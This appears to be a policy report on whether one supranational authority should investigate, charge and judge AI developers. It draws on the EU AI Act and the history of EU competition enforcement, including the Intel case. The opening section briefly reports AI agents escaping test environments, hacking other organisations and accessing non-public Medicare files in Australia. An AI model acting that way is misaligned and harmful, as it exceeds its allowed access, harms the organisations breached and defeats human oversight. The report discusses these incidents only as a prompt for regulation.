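# Single-Body Enforcement of Supranational AI Rules: Investigating, Prosecuting and Deciding in One Authority

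## The three powers and the ways to divide them

In single-body enforcement, one authority investigates a suspected breach of a rule, brings the charge and makes the first binding decision on it. Competition lawyers call this the integrated agency model. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has enforced competition law this way for over sixty years, and since August 2026 it has held comparable powers over the companies that build the most capable AI. Proposals for a global AI authority raise, on a larger scale, the question of whether the body that accuses a developer should also judge it.

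When a regulator suspects a developer of breaking a binding safety rule, somebody has to gather the evidence, somebody has to accuse the firm, and somebody has to decide whether the accusation holds. Somebody may also have the power to overturn that decision. The European Commission may soon open such a case. In the summer of 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had left test environments and hacked other organisations. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both firms. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

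The same people pointed to a legal difficulty. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains exemptions for research, but the escapes might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the case goes ahead, the Commission will investigate, bring the charge and decide how far the exemptions reach. A court will review that decision only if a firm challenges it.

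### What the rules require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing such models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues included every highly capable model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. EU law instead uses the legal category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", to which the European Commission can add models based on criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

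Providers of these models have extra duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists them from the Commission's guidelines: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weak points and ways to misuse it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Most of these duties call for judgement. It is easy to establish whether a firm filed an incident report, but experts can disagree about whether its risk assessment was good enough, so it matters who decides.

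### Investigation, prosecution, adjudication

*Investigation* is the gathering of evidence through written requests for documents and information, inspections of a firm's premises and records, and, for AI, evaluations of the model itself. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, to test the model, with access that can extend to the source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It first used these powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety and security and went to developers the Commission has not named. Another went to more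 than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and a firm that receives one has not yet been accused of anything.

*Prosecution* means choosing which cases to pursue and bringing the charge. In EU competition cases, the charge is called the statement of objections, and the firm replies to it. Article 101 of the AI Act has a close equivalent. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond. This stage attracts less notice than the verdict, though *Greenlighting Administrative Prosecution* (Asimow, 2022) is a full report on how staff at US agencies that also judge cases decide whether to charge a suspect.

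The power to charge includes the power to drop a case. Under Article 93, a provider may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then has new legal obligations even though nobody has found a breach.

*Adjudication* means applying a general rule to the facts of one case, with legal consequences for the firm. It covers finding a breach, ordering a remedy and setting a fine. The remedies in Article 93 go as far as restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission may "request" these measures, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

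Asimow (2015), in *Five Models of Administrative Adjudication*, gives a usable way to tell where adjudication starts. He separates the conclusion that an agency's staff reach on their own from the "initial decision", which comes out of the first proceeding where the private party can formally present its case against that conclusion. The initial decision is binding unless a higher level overturns it. This is the "first binding decision" in the definition of single-body enforcement.

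In practice the powers overlap. Article 101 also permits fines for withholding information or refusing access to a model, so the Commission can rule on a dispute about its own investigation long before it decides the main charge.

### Three designs

| Design | Who investigates | Who charges | Who takes the first binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-body enforcement | The authority | The authority | The authority |
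| Internal separation (a form of single-body enforcement) | The authority's investigating staff | The authority | Other people inside the authority, whom rules keep apart from the investigators |
| Split enforcement | An agency | The same agency | A separate court or tribunal |

Asimow illustrates the stakes with a transport ministry that licenses ferries and forbids them to dump waste in the water. A former employee reports that a ferry operator did so. The operator denies it and says he fired the man for incompetence. The questions to decide are which of them is telling the truth and, if the operator did dump waste, whether he should lose his licence or pay a fine.

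In a single body without separation, the officials who investigated the complaint also hear the operator, as part of their investigation. They may well be fair, but the operator has to persuade people who are already leaning towards a conclusion. Under internal separation, a hearing officer who works for the ministry but took no part in the case listens to both sides and decides. Under split enforcement, the ministry has to persuade a court or tribunal that it does not control.

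Asimow puts EU-level decisions in the group without separation and the typical US agency in the group with it. American competition law also contains the split design. Gomes (2013), in *Administrative Adjudication in Antitrust*, contrasts the Federal Trade Commission, which can judge cases internally, with the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, which decides whether to file a complaint and leaves a federal judge to rule on legality.

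There are intermediate forms. In the British and Australian tribunal system that Asimow describes, the agency makes the initial decision and an independent tribunal reconsiders the case. Brazil has separated prosecution from adjudication but kept both within the administration. In *Decision-Making Powers and Institutional Design in Competition Cases*, Martinez and Tavares de Araujo (2014) find that this separation has benefits but reduces efficiency and productivity. An authority's performance also depends on more than how its powers are divided. Kovacic and Hyman (2012) count nine major choices a government faces in setting up competition enforcement, and they stress that the choices depend on one another.

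### Appeal and review

Any of these designs can have a court above it, but the powers of those courts differ greatly. In an appeal on the merits, the court can decide the case again, hear new evidence, form its own view of the witnesses and substitute its own penalty. In a review of legality, which is narrower, the court checks whether the authority followed the law and the proper procedure and whether the evidence could reasonably support its conclusion. Under this narrower review, judges who would have believed the ferry operator must still uphold the loss of his licence if the ministry's view was reasonable.

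Asimow makes a related distinction between "open" review, in which both sides can bring new evidence and arguments to court, and "closed" review, in which the record is already fixed. He also observes that countries tend to rely on one stage above the others to get the right result, because they lack the resources to invest equally in all of them. The fairness of a single body therefore depends partly on how a court reviews its decisions. A one-sided first decision is nearly final if the court defers to it, but can be corrected, though expensively, if the court starts afresh.

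European lawyers use *full jurisdiction* to mean a court's power to re-examine all questions of fact and law in a decision and to change it, including the fine. The AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which the court may cancel, reduce or increase. That grant covers decisions that fix a fine but not the measures in Article 93. A developer contesting the withdrawal of its model therefore has to rely on the ordinary review of legality, even though losing the European market for a flagship model could cost it far more than a fine.

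### Before harm and after it

An authority can punish a firm after something goes wrong, or supervise it to prevent that. Anderljung and colleagues discuss both a supervisory authority that identifies and sanctions non-compliance and a licence required before a developer deploys a model, or possibly before it develops one. Their case for acting early rests on three properties of frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread fast. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that this spread is hard to undo, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run it) once they have left the developer's control.

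A fine under Article 101 of the AI Act punishes a breach, whether or not it harmed anyone. Mitigation measures under Article 93 require only that an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Other legal systems and other parts of EU law also provide for *interim measures*, urgent binding orders that an authority or court issues before finally deciding a case.

Some current proposals apply earlier in a model's life. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with employee-like access to the company. According to Biometric Update, the legal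 scholar Federico Fusco prefers a lighter scheme without licences, in which developers confidentially notify a regulator and assess and mitigate the risks where serious cyber capability is combined with foreseeable exposure.

The timing of enforcement affects which cases the adjudicator must decide and what evidence it weighs. An authority that punishes can choose its cases, but one that runs a licensing regime, or a notification system in which firms file and wait for clearance, has to answer everyone who applies. After an incident, the authority mainly has to establish what happened. Before one, it has to judge a forecast, and a developer that loses cannot easily show that the forecast was wrong.

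### Binding firms and binding states

A *supranational* body is created by states, and its decisions bind states or firms directly, without each state consenting to each decision. The Commission's rules on general-purpose models, for example, apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An *intergovernmental* body is a meeting place for sovereign states. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, treats organisations such as the United Nations and the G20 as coordinators, whose main purpose is to align their members' efforts.

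Some intergovernmental bodies judge whether governments regulate their companies properly, but do not inspect the companies directly. Actualno's *„Сив списък“ за AI като при прането на пари* cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The Task Force puts states with deficient controls on grey and black lists, and banks then stop doing business there. About 200 jurisdictions apply its standards, so pressure on states can reach firms, although the Task Force never charges or fines firms itself.

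Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, argues that a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development has little prospect for now (Trager, 2026, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*). He proposes an AI standards body that would leave national regulators to investigate and punish developers. Single-body enforcement above the state requires more of governments, which would have to let an outside authority act directly on their companies.

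The usual argument for a supranational authority starts from the fact that AI crosses borders while regulators' powers are national. A system built in one country, hosted in another and sold worldwide faces different rules in each, according to Biometric Update. Its failures can also cross borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. National orders can affect people in other countries too. In June a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, and users abroad lost a service because of a decision by a government that is not accountable to them.

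### Capacity and legitimacy

The following chapters apply two tests to every authority. The first is capacity, which is whether the body can handle its caseload. Stix counts both infrastructure and people as part of capacity. For an enforcement body, the relevant facts are how many cases arrive, how many it can decline to pursue, how long each one takes, and whether its staff can evaluate a model without relying on the developer's account. Speed matters a good deal because a sound decision may protect nobody if the developer has already replaced the model.

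The second test is legitimacy, meaning whether those bound by an authority's decisions have reason to accept them. A fined firm's displeasure proves little. Legitimacy depends on whether the firm had a fair hearing before someone impartial, whether politicians stayed out of the decision, and whether a court could correct a mistake. Gomes reports that scholars credit the integrated model with expertise, consistency, accountability and administrative efficiency, but also see a risk of biased deciders and weaker due process. She also quotes the competition scholars Eleanor Fox and Michael Trebilcock, who warn that combining the functions may make agencies "judges in their own cause", at least in perception. Actual bias and the appearance of bias call for different evidence, because actual bias should affect how cases come out, while the structure of the body can be enough to create the appearance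 of bias.

A supranational body also needs governments to accept its decisions. Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with Washington, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

The tests can conflict. Trebilcock and Iacobucci (2010), in *Designing Competition Law Institutions*, observe that administrative efficiency may somewhat weaken due process, and Brazil's experience suggests that dividing roles more strictly reduces efficiency. But an authority can also be both inefficient and unfair, since a firm that spends years under an open accusation has reason to complain about unfairness as well as delay.

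## How notifications overloaded the European Commission, 1962 to 2004

By 1967, only a few years after gaining the power to decide competition cases, the European Commission had a backlog of 37,450. Most were requests for permission from firms that nobody had accused of anything. The Commission never cleared the backlog by deciding cases. Over the next three decades it found ways to keep firms from filing and to close files without a ruling, and in 2004 the EU abolished the filing system. Opponents of single-body enforcement might cite this history, but it is weak evidence that one authority cannot investigate, charge and judge for a whole continent, because so few of the cases involved an accusation.

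### Regulation 17

The firms needed permission because of Article 85 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, since renumbered twice. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. The second makes those agreements void, so courts will not enforce them. The third allows exceptions for agreements with enough economic benefit. For instance, a manufacturer that promises a dealer an exclusive territory shuts out other dealers, but without the promise the dealer may not invest in selling the product.

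The treaty left open who should grant the exceptions. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) reports that some negotiators wanted agreements to be valid automatically if they met the conditions, as French law provided. Others wanted an authority to approve them first, as German law required for agreements between competitors. The negotiators settled on the phrase "may, however, be declared inapplicable", which permitted either system. This left the choice to the Council, where the member states' ministers legislate, and it chose to require prior approval.

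Under the EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962), an agreement that fell within the prohibition was unlawful from the start, without the need for a decision. Firms that wanted an exemption had to notify the agreement to the Commission. For agreements already in force, the original deadline was 1 August 1962. A few categories did not have to be notified, such as agreements between firms from one member state that did not concern imports or exports. Only the Commission could grant exemptions. National authorities could still enforce the prohibition, but they lost jurisdiction over a case as soon as the Commission opened its own procedure.

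To grant an exemption, the Commission had to investigate the agreement, publish a notice so that third parties could comment, consult a committee of national officials, and then adopt and publish a decision. The exemption ran for a fixed period, could carry conditions, and usually could not cover the time before the firms had filed. Firms that believed the prohibition did not apply to them could ask for a certificate saying so, known as negative clearance.

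The notification system made sense in 1962 because officials in Brussels knew little about the markets they had to police, victims of cartels rarely complained, and Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law. Filings would supply information, and a single decision-maker would interpret an untested rule the same way in all six countries. But in March 1961, before the Council acted, the Economic and Social Committee, which advises on EU legislation, warned that approval work could swamp the Commission and leave it no time to examine agreements in depth. In 1999 the Commission conceded that the committee had been right.

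### Why so many firms filed

Filing was formally voluntary, but a firm that did not file risked having a contract that no court would enforce. Filing also protected the firm from fines long before it received an answer. Although fines under Regulation 17 could reach 10% of turnover, the Commission could not normally fine a firm for conduct that the firm had described in its notification and that took place while the case was pending. The Commission could lift this immunity after a preliminary examination, but it hardly ever did.

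Filing could also stall a case in a national court. The court could not grant an exemption, so it might suspend its proceedings until the Commission decided. Companies began to notify agreements to cause such delays, and in 1997 the Commission announced that it felt justified in giving these filings low priority.

Regulation 17 set no deadline for the Commission to rule, and a firm with a doubtful agreement had little reason to want one. Secret cartels did not notify their agreements, so the Commission was spending its time on notifications that contained almost none of the conduct it most needed to find. By its own count, in more than 35 years it prohibited only nine notified agreements about which nobody had complained.

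### Shortening the queue

The Commission began with small agreements, holding in a 1964 decision that the prohibition covered only agreements that affected competition *appreciably*. The Court of Justice endorsed this test in 1969, and the Commission's 1970 notice on agreements of minor importance set numerical thresholds for it. Other notices explained when contracts with commercial agents, or cooperation between firms, would normally be lawful. Firms and their lawyers could then assess an agreement themselves instead of notifying it. But a notice stated only the Commission's opinion, and a national court might not agree with it.

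*Block exemptions* offered more certainty. From 1965 the Council allowed the Commission to exempt whole categories of agreement by regulation, so that a contract matching the description was lawful without any filing. By 1999 eight such regulations were in force, covering matters from franchising and car sales to joint research. They were binding law, so they protected firms in court. They also reduced individual applications considerably, although a firm with an unusual contract still had to file. But because the regulations specified which agreements and clauses qualified, firms had reason to write their contracts to fit the text even where another arrangement suited their business better. The Commission later called this a "straight-jacket effect".

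For firms that did file, the Commission introduced the *comfort letter* in the early 1970s. In each letter, a director in its competition department stated that, on the information available, the agreement either fell outside the prohibition or qualified for exemption. The Commission could then generally skip the published notice, the committee and much of the translation. By the late 1990s it was sending 150 to 200 letters a year. More than 90% of notifications ended with a letter or with the Commission simply closing the file. Formal decisions accounted for about 6% of all the cases it closed.

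In 1980 the Court of Justice ruled that a comfort letter was neither an exemption nor a negative clearance, and that it did not bind national courts, which could treat it as one fact among others. A firm that had filed to obtain legal certainty could therefore wait for its letter, receive it, and still lose in court. Without a published notice, competitors rarely had a chance to object. The Commission had dropped the steps that gave outsiders a hearing to cope with the number of notifications, so its shortage of capacity had also become a problem of legitimacy.

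By 1996 the backlog was far below the 37,450 of 1967. European Voice (1997) put it at 1,200 antitrust cases, up from fewer than 1,000 in earlier years. The two figures may not count the same things, but the drop is too large for that to explain. Most of it probably came from block exemptions and files that lapsed without an answer, since comfort letters, at 200 a year, would have taken almost two centuries to clear the 1967 backlog. Karel Van Miert, the competition commissioner, still called the backlog "a very serious problem". He said his 450 officials, who also handled mergers and state subsidies, had to concentrate on high-profile cases.

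### The diagnosis of 1999

By then the staff time the queue consumed mattered more than its length. Between 1988 and 1998 the Commission opened only 13% of its new cases on its own initiative, and the rest began as notifications or complaints. In 1998 it had 153 officials investigating competition cases, against about 1,222 in the member states, though the Commission cautions that such counts are hard to compare. The national officials could do little to relieve the Commission's staff because they had no power to grant exemptions. The EU also expected to grow from 15 members to more than 20.

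In the White Paper, the Commission considered several ways to fix the notification system before proposing to abolish it. Its reasons for rejecting these fixes reveal much about how the overload worked.

The German cartel office had proposed sharing the power to exempt and sending each case to the authority nearest its centre of gravity. The Commission objected that this would redistribute the filings without reducing their number. A national exemption would also have had no force outside its own country, so it could not have settled a cross-border case. Allocating cases by turnover, with smaller ones going to national authorities, would have required every member state to run its own notification system.

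Simpler procedures had what the Commission called a "perverse effect", because more firms would ask for a formal decision if they could count on getting one. The same problem affected the idea of exempting any agreement to which the Commission raised no objection within six months. Some block exemptions already contained such a procedure. Extending it to all agreements would have given firms a powerful incentive to notify them, and the Commission did not have the staff to check the notifications in time.

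The Commission therefore proposed to end notification. An agreement that met the conditions for an exception would be valid from the day the firms concluded it, and any authority or court that applied the prohibition would also apply the exception. The Commission wanted to keep prior approval only for certain production joint ventures, because firms that have merged their operations cannot easily separate them. A similar worry about irreversible steps underlies proposals to license AI models before release. The draft law omitted the joint-venture proposal, which the Commission deferred to a later revision of the merger rules.

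Industry associations and lawyers had mixed reactions, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)582* (2000). Hardly anyone defended the existing system, but many feared that national authorities would interpret the same rule differently and that companies would lose the assurance the Commission had at least sometimes given them.

### Many enforcers in place of one

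The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) took effect on 1 May 2004. It abolished notification and gave national authorities and courts the power to apply the whole rule, including the exception. Firms must now assess their own agreements. The authority has to prove the restriction, and a firm that invokes the exception has to prove that it meets the conditions.

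The Commission and the national authorities now share the work through the European Competition Network. Bulst (2012) explains in *Competition Law (Procedure)* that a single authority should in principle handle each case, and cases rarely move from the authority that received the complaint or started the investigation. National authorities send the Commission their draft decisions before adopting them. If the Commission sees a serious problem, it can open proceedings itself under Article 11(6), which removes the national authority's power to act. Bulst describes this as a last resort that exists mainly in theory. The Commission can also decline a complaint that lacks sufficient European interest.

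Together, these rules gave the Commission control over its own caseload, which it had lacked for forty years. It can take the cases that matter across borders and leave the others to national authorities that have full power to decide them. This division of work depended heavily on a functioning authority in every member state, which matters to anyone designing a supranational authority. Countries had built most of these national authorities during the decades when the Commission held its monopoly.

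Investigating, prosecuting and deciding generally stayed in one authority under the new division of labour. The European Commission's *Enhancing competition enforcement by the Member States' competition authorities* (2014), a staff paper on the first ten years, reported that a large majority of member states had a single authority that investigated cases and decided them, subject to court review. About half of these authorities separated the two functions internally. A small minority of states sent cases to a court for a ruling or a penalty. Several countries had earlier used separate administrative bodies to investigate and decide, but all had since merged them. Over the ten years, the Commission and the national authorities together adopted more than 780 enforcement decisions, though the smaller countries' authorities often had too little money or too few staff.

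### Still slow after notification

In its 2009 report on the reform, as Bulst summarises it, the Commission credited the regulation with more effective enforcement and listed some differences between national procedures that deserved attention. However, an authority is unlikely to be the strictest judge of its own reform. For a later evaluation, which ran from 2022 to 2024, the Commission commissioned an outside study that drew on more than 250 interviews with lawyers, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*.

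That evaluation also found other problems. Companies took 40 to 90 days to answer formal demands for information, according to the law firm Steptoe. To impose interim measures, the Commission had to prove "serious and irreparable damage to competition", a test that the evaluation judged too strict. Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, note that 15 national authorities apply the same test while 12 apply an easier one. Austria requires only prima facie evidence of an infringement, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

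Investigations into restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance still took five years on average, according to Paul Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). The case against Google over its shopping service took more than seven years. Ending notification let the Commission choose its cases but did not make each one quick. The remaining delays arise within the cases themselves, and an authority dealing with a fast-moving technology would have to worry about them even if it had few cases.

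In July 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on revising Regulation 1/2003 to speed up enforcement and improve cooperation with national authorities and courts. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) counts 73 respondents, including companies, law firms and associations. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* (2026) sums up their views on investigative powers as "bigger reach, tighter guardrails". MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among the member states to follow from 2027.

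### Merger control

EU competition law still required some filing after 2004. Since 1990, firms planning a large merger have had to notify the Commission, which investigates the deal and decides whether to allow it. By the White Paper's reasoning, this regime should have collapsed, because filing is compulsory and only the Commission can grant clearance.

Merger control has brought the European Commission far fewer notifications than Regulation 17 did. The Commission received 9,647 merger notifications between September 1990 and May 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The busiest year was 2018, with 414, and there were 392 in 2024. By 1967, Regulation 17 had left the Commission with almost four times that 1990 to 2025 total.

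Turnover thresholds account for much of the difference. A merger below them generally falls outside the EU regime, so the firms have no duty or reason to notify the Commission. The Commission pointed out in 1999 that thresholds could not limit notifications of agreements in the same way. Article 85 covers any agreement that may affect trade between member states, whatever the size of the firms, so a threshold would only have determined which authority received the notification. Companies also merge far less often than they sign contracts such as distribution agreements.

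Merger control also has statutory deadlines, which prevent the Commission from letting files pile up. But the rejected six-month rule for agreements shows that a deadline can attract more filings as well as speed up their handling. A deadline is safe only if something else limits the number of filings. The 1997 staff shortage also strained merger work, and filings then rose from 168 that year to 335 in 2001.

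### Where the overload came from

Combining the three powers does not explain the overload, because the same trouble did not appear under Article 86. That article, which prohibited the abuse of a dominant position, also let the Commission investigate, charge and decide. But it offered no exemption to apply for, and national authorities and courts could enforce it alongside the Commission from the start. The White Paper's account of the overload concerns Article 85. Since 2004 the Commission has kept all three powers under that rule as well, without a backlog of notifications.

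Splitting enforcement between two bodies would not have prevented the overload. If the Council had left investigation to the Commission in 1962 but given an independent tribunal the sole power to exempt, firms would have filed the same agreements for the same reasons, and both bodies would have had to work on each file.

The White Paper's account of why firms filed notifications follows from the text of Regulation 17, which gave firms immunity from fines if they filed and made an exemption from the Commission the only route to an enforceable contract. The Commission was unlikely to suggest giving up its power of decision, and the White Paper contained no option for doing so, but this account does not depend on the Commission's good faith.

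The Commission's monopoly on clearance and the filing requirement were hard to separate. As long as an agreement needs an official act to become valid, firms will ask for that act, and if only one authority can perform it, they will all ask that authority. The Commission had no strict duty to answer each request and often gave no formal answer, but this left the firms with the uncertainty. Merger control suggests that an authority can cope even with this arrangement if the law limits who may file, but Regulation 17 set no effective limit.

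Each file took more work because the Commission was a supranational authority. By 1999 an exemption required publication in 11 languages and consultation with officials from 15 countries. A national authority would have had much less translation and consultation to do, but a European tribunal deciding the same cases would still have needed the translations.

Combining functions did cause one problem. The department that cleared harmless agreements was also responsible for finding cartels, so every filing took time away from investigation. A separate clearance office with its own staff would also have had a long queue, but the investigators could have kept working. This is a reason to separate licensing from enforcement, but it has no bearing on whether the official who brings a charge should also decide it.

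## The European Commission as investigator, prosecutor and first judge

In a European competition case, essentially the same Commission officials write the charge and the decision. The Commissioners, who are politicians, adopt the decision by majority vote, and the firm can then challenge it in court. Lawyers who defend companies have attacked this arrangement for decades. As fines rose above €1 billion, they also argued that it violated the right to a fair trial. The European courts have rejected that argument, provided that judges thoroughly re-examine the Commission's decisions.

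### A case from complaint to fine

The case against Intel, the American chipmaker, began in October 2000 with a complaint from its rival AMD. Such complaints go to the Commission's Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition). A case team from the unit responsible for the industry handles every phase of a case, under DG Competition's senior managers.

The team first decides whether the complaint deserves an investigation. According to the European Commission's *Proceedings for the application of Articles 101 and 102 TFEU*, DG Competition concentrates on cases where it thinks it will probably find an infringement. That is a sensible use of staff, but it means investigators start with an opinion about the case.

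The case team gathers evidence by sending written requests for information and inspecting company premises, usually without warning. Forrester (2012), a Brussels lawyer in private practice, describes these powers as wide, effective and intrusive in *Facts are chiels that winna ding*. Karayanidi notes in *Does the European Commission Have Too Much Power Enforcing European Competition Law?* that inspectors can also search a manager's home or car if they reasonably suspect that business records are there. A home search requires a national judge's approval, so it is one of the few points before the final decision when an outsider can stop the case team.

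The team also controls the record. Temple Lang (2011), in *Three Possibilities for Reform of the Procedure of the European Commission*, recounts that Intel complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, because DG Competition had kept no record of an important meeting. The department argued that it did not have to keep one, but the Ombudsman disagreed.

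Intel received its statement of objections in July 2007, almost seven years after AMD complained. The case team drafts this document, and the Commission's lawyers, an economist, the team's superiors and the Competition Commissioner's private office review it. The firm then gets access to the file, which contains the documents DG Competition has collected. It does not see internal papers or, as a rule, anything that lobbyists have sent to other Commissioners. The firm sees documents that arrive after the statement of objections only if the Commission plans to rely on them, so it may never see a late document that would help its defence.

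The firm replies in writing and can ask for an oral hearing, which is run by an official called the Hearing Officer. The people who wrote the charge attend, but the Director-General and the Competition Commissioner generally do not, according to Temple Lang. The firm cannot cross-examine witnesses. Möllmann (2014), in *Due Process in Antitrust Proceedings Before the European Commission*, thinks this hurts the Commission too, because cross-examination would test the case team's evidence.

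The case team then drafts the decision. National competition authorities comment on the draft through an Advisory Committee, the Competition Commissioner proposes the decision, and the full College of Commissioners votes on it. Temple Lang doubts that the other Commissioners read these decisions, though their staff may.

In May 2009 the College fined Intel €1.06 billion. It found that Intel had given computer makers hidden rebates for buying all or almost all of their processors from Intel, and had paid them to delay or cancel products containing a competitor's chips. The law caps a fine at 10% of the firm's total turnover in the previous business year, and Intel's fine was about 4%.

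### Who checks the case team

Several people examine the case team's work before the vote. They differ in how independent they are of the team and in what they can do if they disagree with it.

| Check | Position | Power over the outcome | What the firm sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Economist | Inside DG Competition, reporting directly to its Director-General | Gives advice | Nothing |
| Peer review panel | Officials from outside the case team, in cases that the Director-General selects | Recommends continuing, changing or dropping the case | Nothing |
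| Legal Service | Outside DG Competition, reporting to the Commission's President | Gives advice that DG Competition must seek | Nothing |
| Hearing Officer | Outside DG Competition, attached to the Competition Commissioner but independent in the role | Rules on some procedural disputes and may advise on substance | A final report on procedure |
| Advisory Committee | Officials of the national competition authorities | Gives an opinion that the Commission must consider but can reject | The opinion, if published or disclosed, which is usually short |

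None of these people can acquit the firm. That decision belongs to the College, which relies on a draft by the officials who brought the charge. The Legal Service is independent of DG Competition, but it must later defend the decision in court, so it has more reason to look for legal weaknesses than to ask whether the firm is innocent.

The peer review panel comes closest to a second opinion on the evidence. Its members have access to the whole file and can recommend that the Commission drop the case. But the firm cannot address them or find out what they thought, and they normally have not attended the hearing.

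Temple Lang considers the Hearing Officer probably the most important safeguard, but an inadequate one. In the final report, the Hearing Officer states whether the firm had a chance to answer each objection, but not whether the answer was convincing. The Commission revised the Hearing Officer's mandate in October 2011, after Temple Lang wrote his paper, but the final report still covers only procedure. Temple Lang also claims that the Competition Commissioner's office has sometimes altered draft decisions without telling the companies, after an official had assured them of the opposite. He names no cases, so outsiders cannot check this.

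The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that reviews its members' competition policies, similarly warned in 2005 that combining investigation and decision may "dampen internal critique" (quoted in Slater, Thomas and Waelbroeck, 2008, *Competition law proceedings before the European Commission*). The Commission replies that its internal checks ensure a sound assessment and that the EU courts review its decisions comprehensively.

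### Bias and the cost of avoiding it

Wouter Wils, a Commission official who later became a Hearing Officer, treated the combination of functions as a trade-off in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* (2004). He compared the Commission with the American system, in which the Justice Department has to persuade a federal court, and asked which decides more accurately and which costs less.

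The threat to accuracy is *prosecutorial bias*, a tendency to find an infringement where a neutral judge with the same evidence would not. It has three sources, none of which requires bad faith. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest, which matters in a department that chooses the cases it expects to win. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. If a rival loses sales after a dominant firm offers rebates, an investigator can easily conclude that the firm must have foreseen the loss. The third source is the wish to justify past effort. By the time Intel answered its statement of objections, dropping the case would have meant admitting that years of work had led nowhere.

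Experiments on other regulators make this worry more credible. In her doctoral research, Coffeng found that 339 supervisory officers generally considered themselves rational and less biased than other people, and telling them about the risks of bias did not change this. In a separate exercise, 47 groups had to pool information to reach a decision. Only a fifth found the best answer, and most followed the initial majority view. Coffeng did not study the Commission, and an exercise lacks the lawyers and opposing arguments of a real case. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a panel of colleagues or a reminder to be objective would remove the bias.

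The other side of Wils's comparison is administrative cost. When one authority does everything, the people who decide already know the file, whereas a separate tribunal has to learn it. The saving is largest when the firm accepts the decision, because no trial is needed. But a firm facing a fine of €1 billion has a strong reason to appeal, and a court then has to go through the whole case again. So single-body enforcement probably saves least in the largest cases, where a biased decision would also do the most damage.

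Everyone in this debate has an interest in it, since Temple Lang, Möllmann, and Slater and colleagues all worked for law firms and Wils worked for the Commission. Readers can check their arguments about structure against the rules, but their impressions of how fair the Commission is in practice deserve more caution. Möllmann concedes that separating investigators from decision-makers might not radically change most outcomes. He thinks the bigger problem is that companies leave the hearing convinced that officials had already made up their minds.

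### Three ways to separate the roles

One remedy is to separate the team that investigates from the team that decides, within the Commission. Möllmann supports this and would leave the Commissioners only a veto. Temple Lang considers a version in which the Commissioners keep the final say. He points out that if the deciding team always prevails when the two teams disagree, its members have become judges and need a judge's status and independence. If someone else has to choose between the teams, he says, it will be the Commissioner's office, advised by the Legal Service and the Chief Economist, all of whom approved the charge.

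He therefore discusses real internal judges with a rank comparable to that of judges on the General Court, the EU court that hears appeals from Commission decisions. They would have to ignore any argument that either side had not seen. EU law limits how far the Commissioners can hand over their powers, so creating these judges would probably require a treaty amendment, as would his second option, a separate competition authority.

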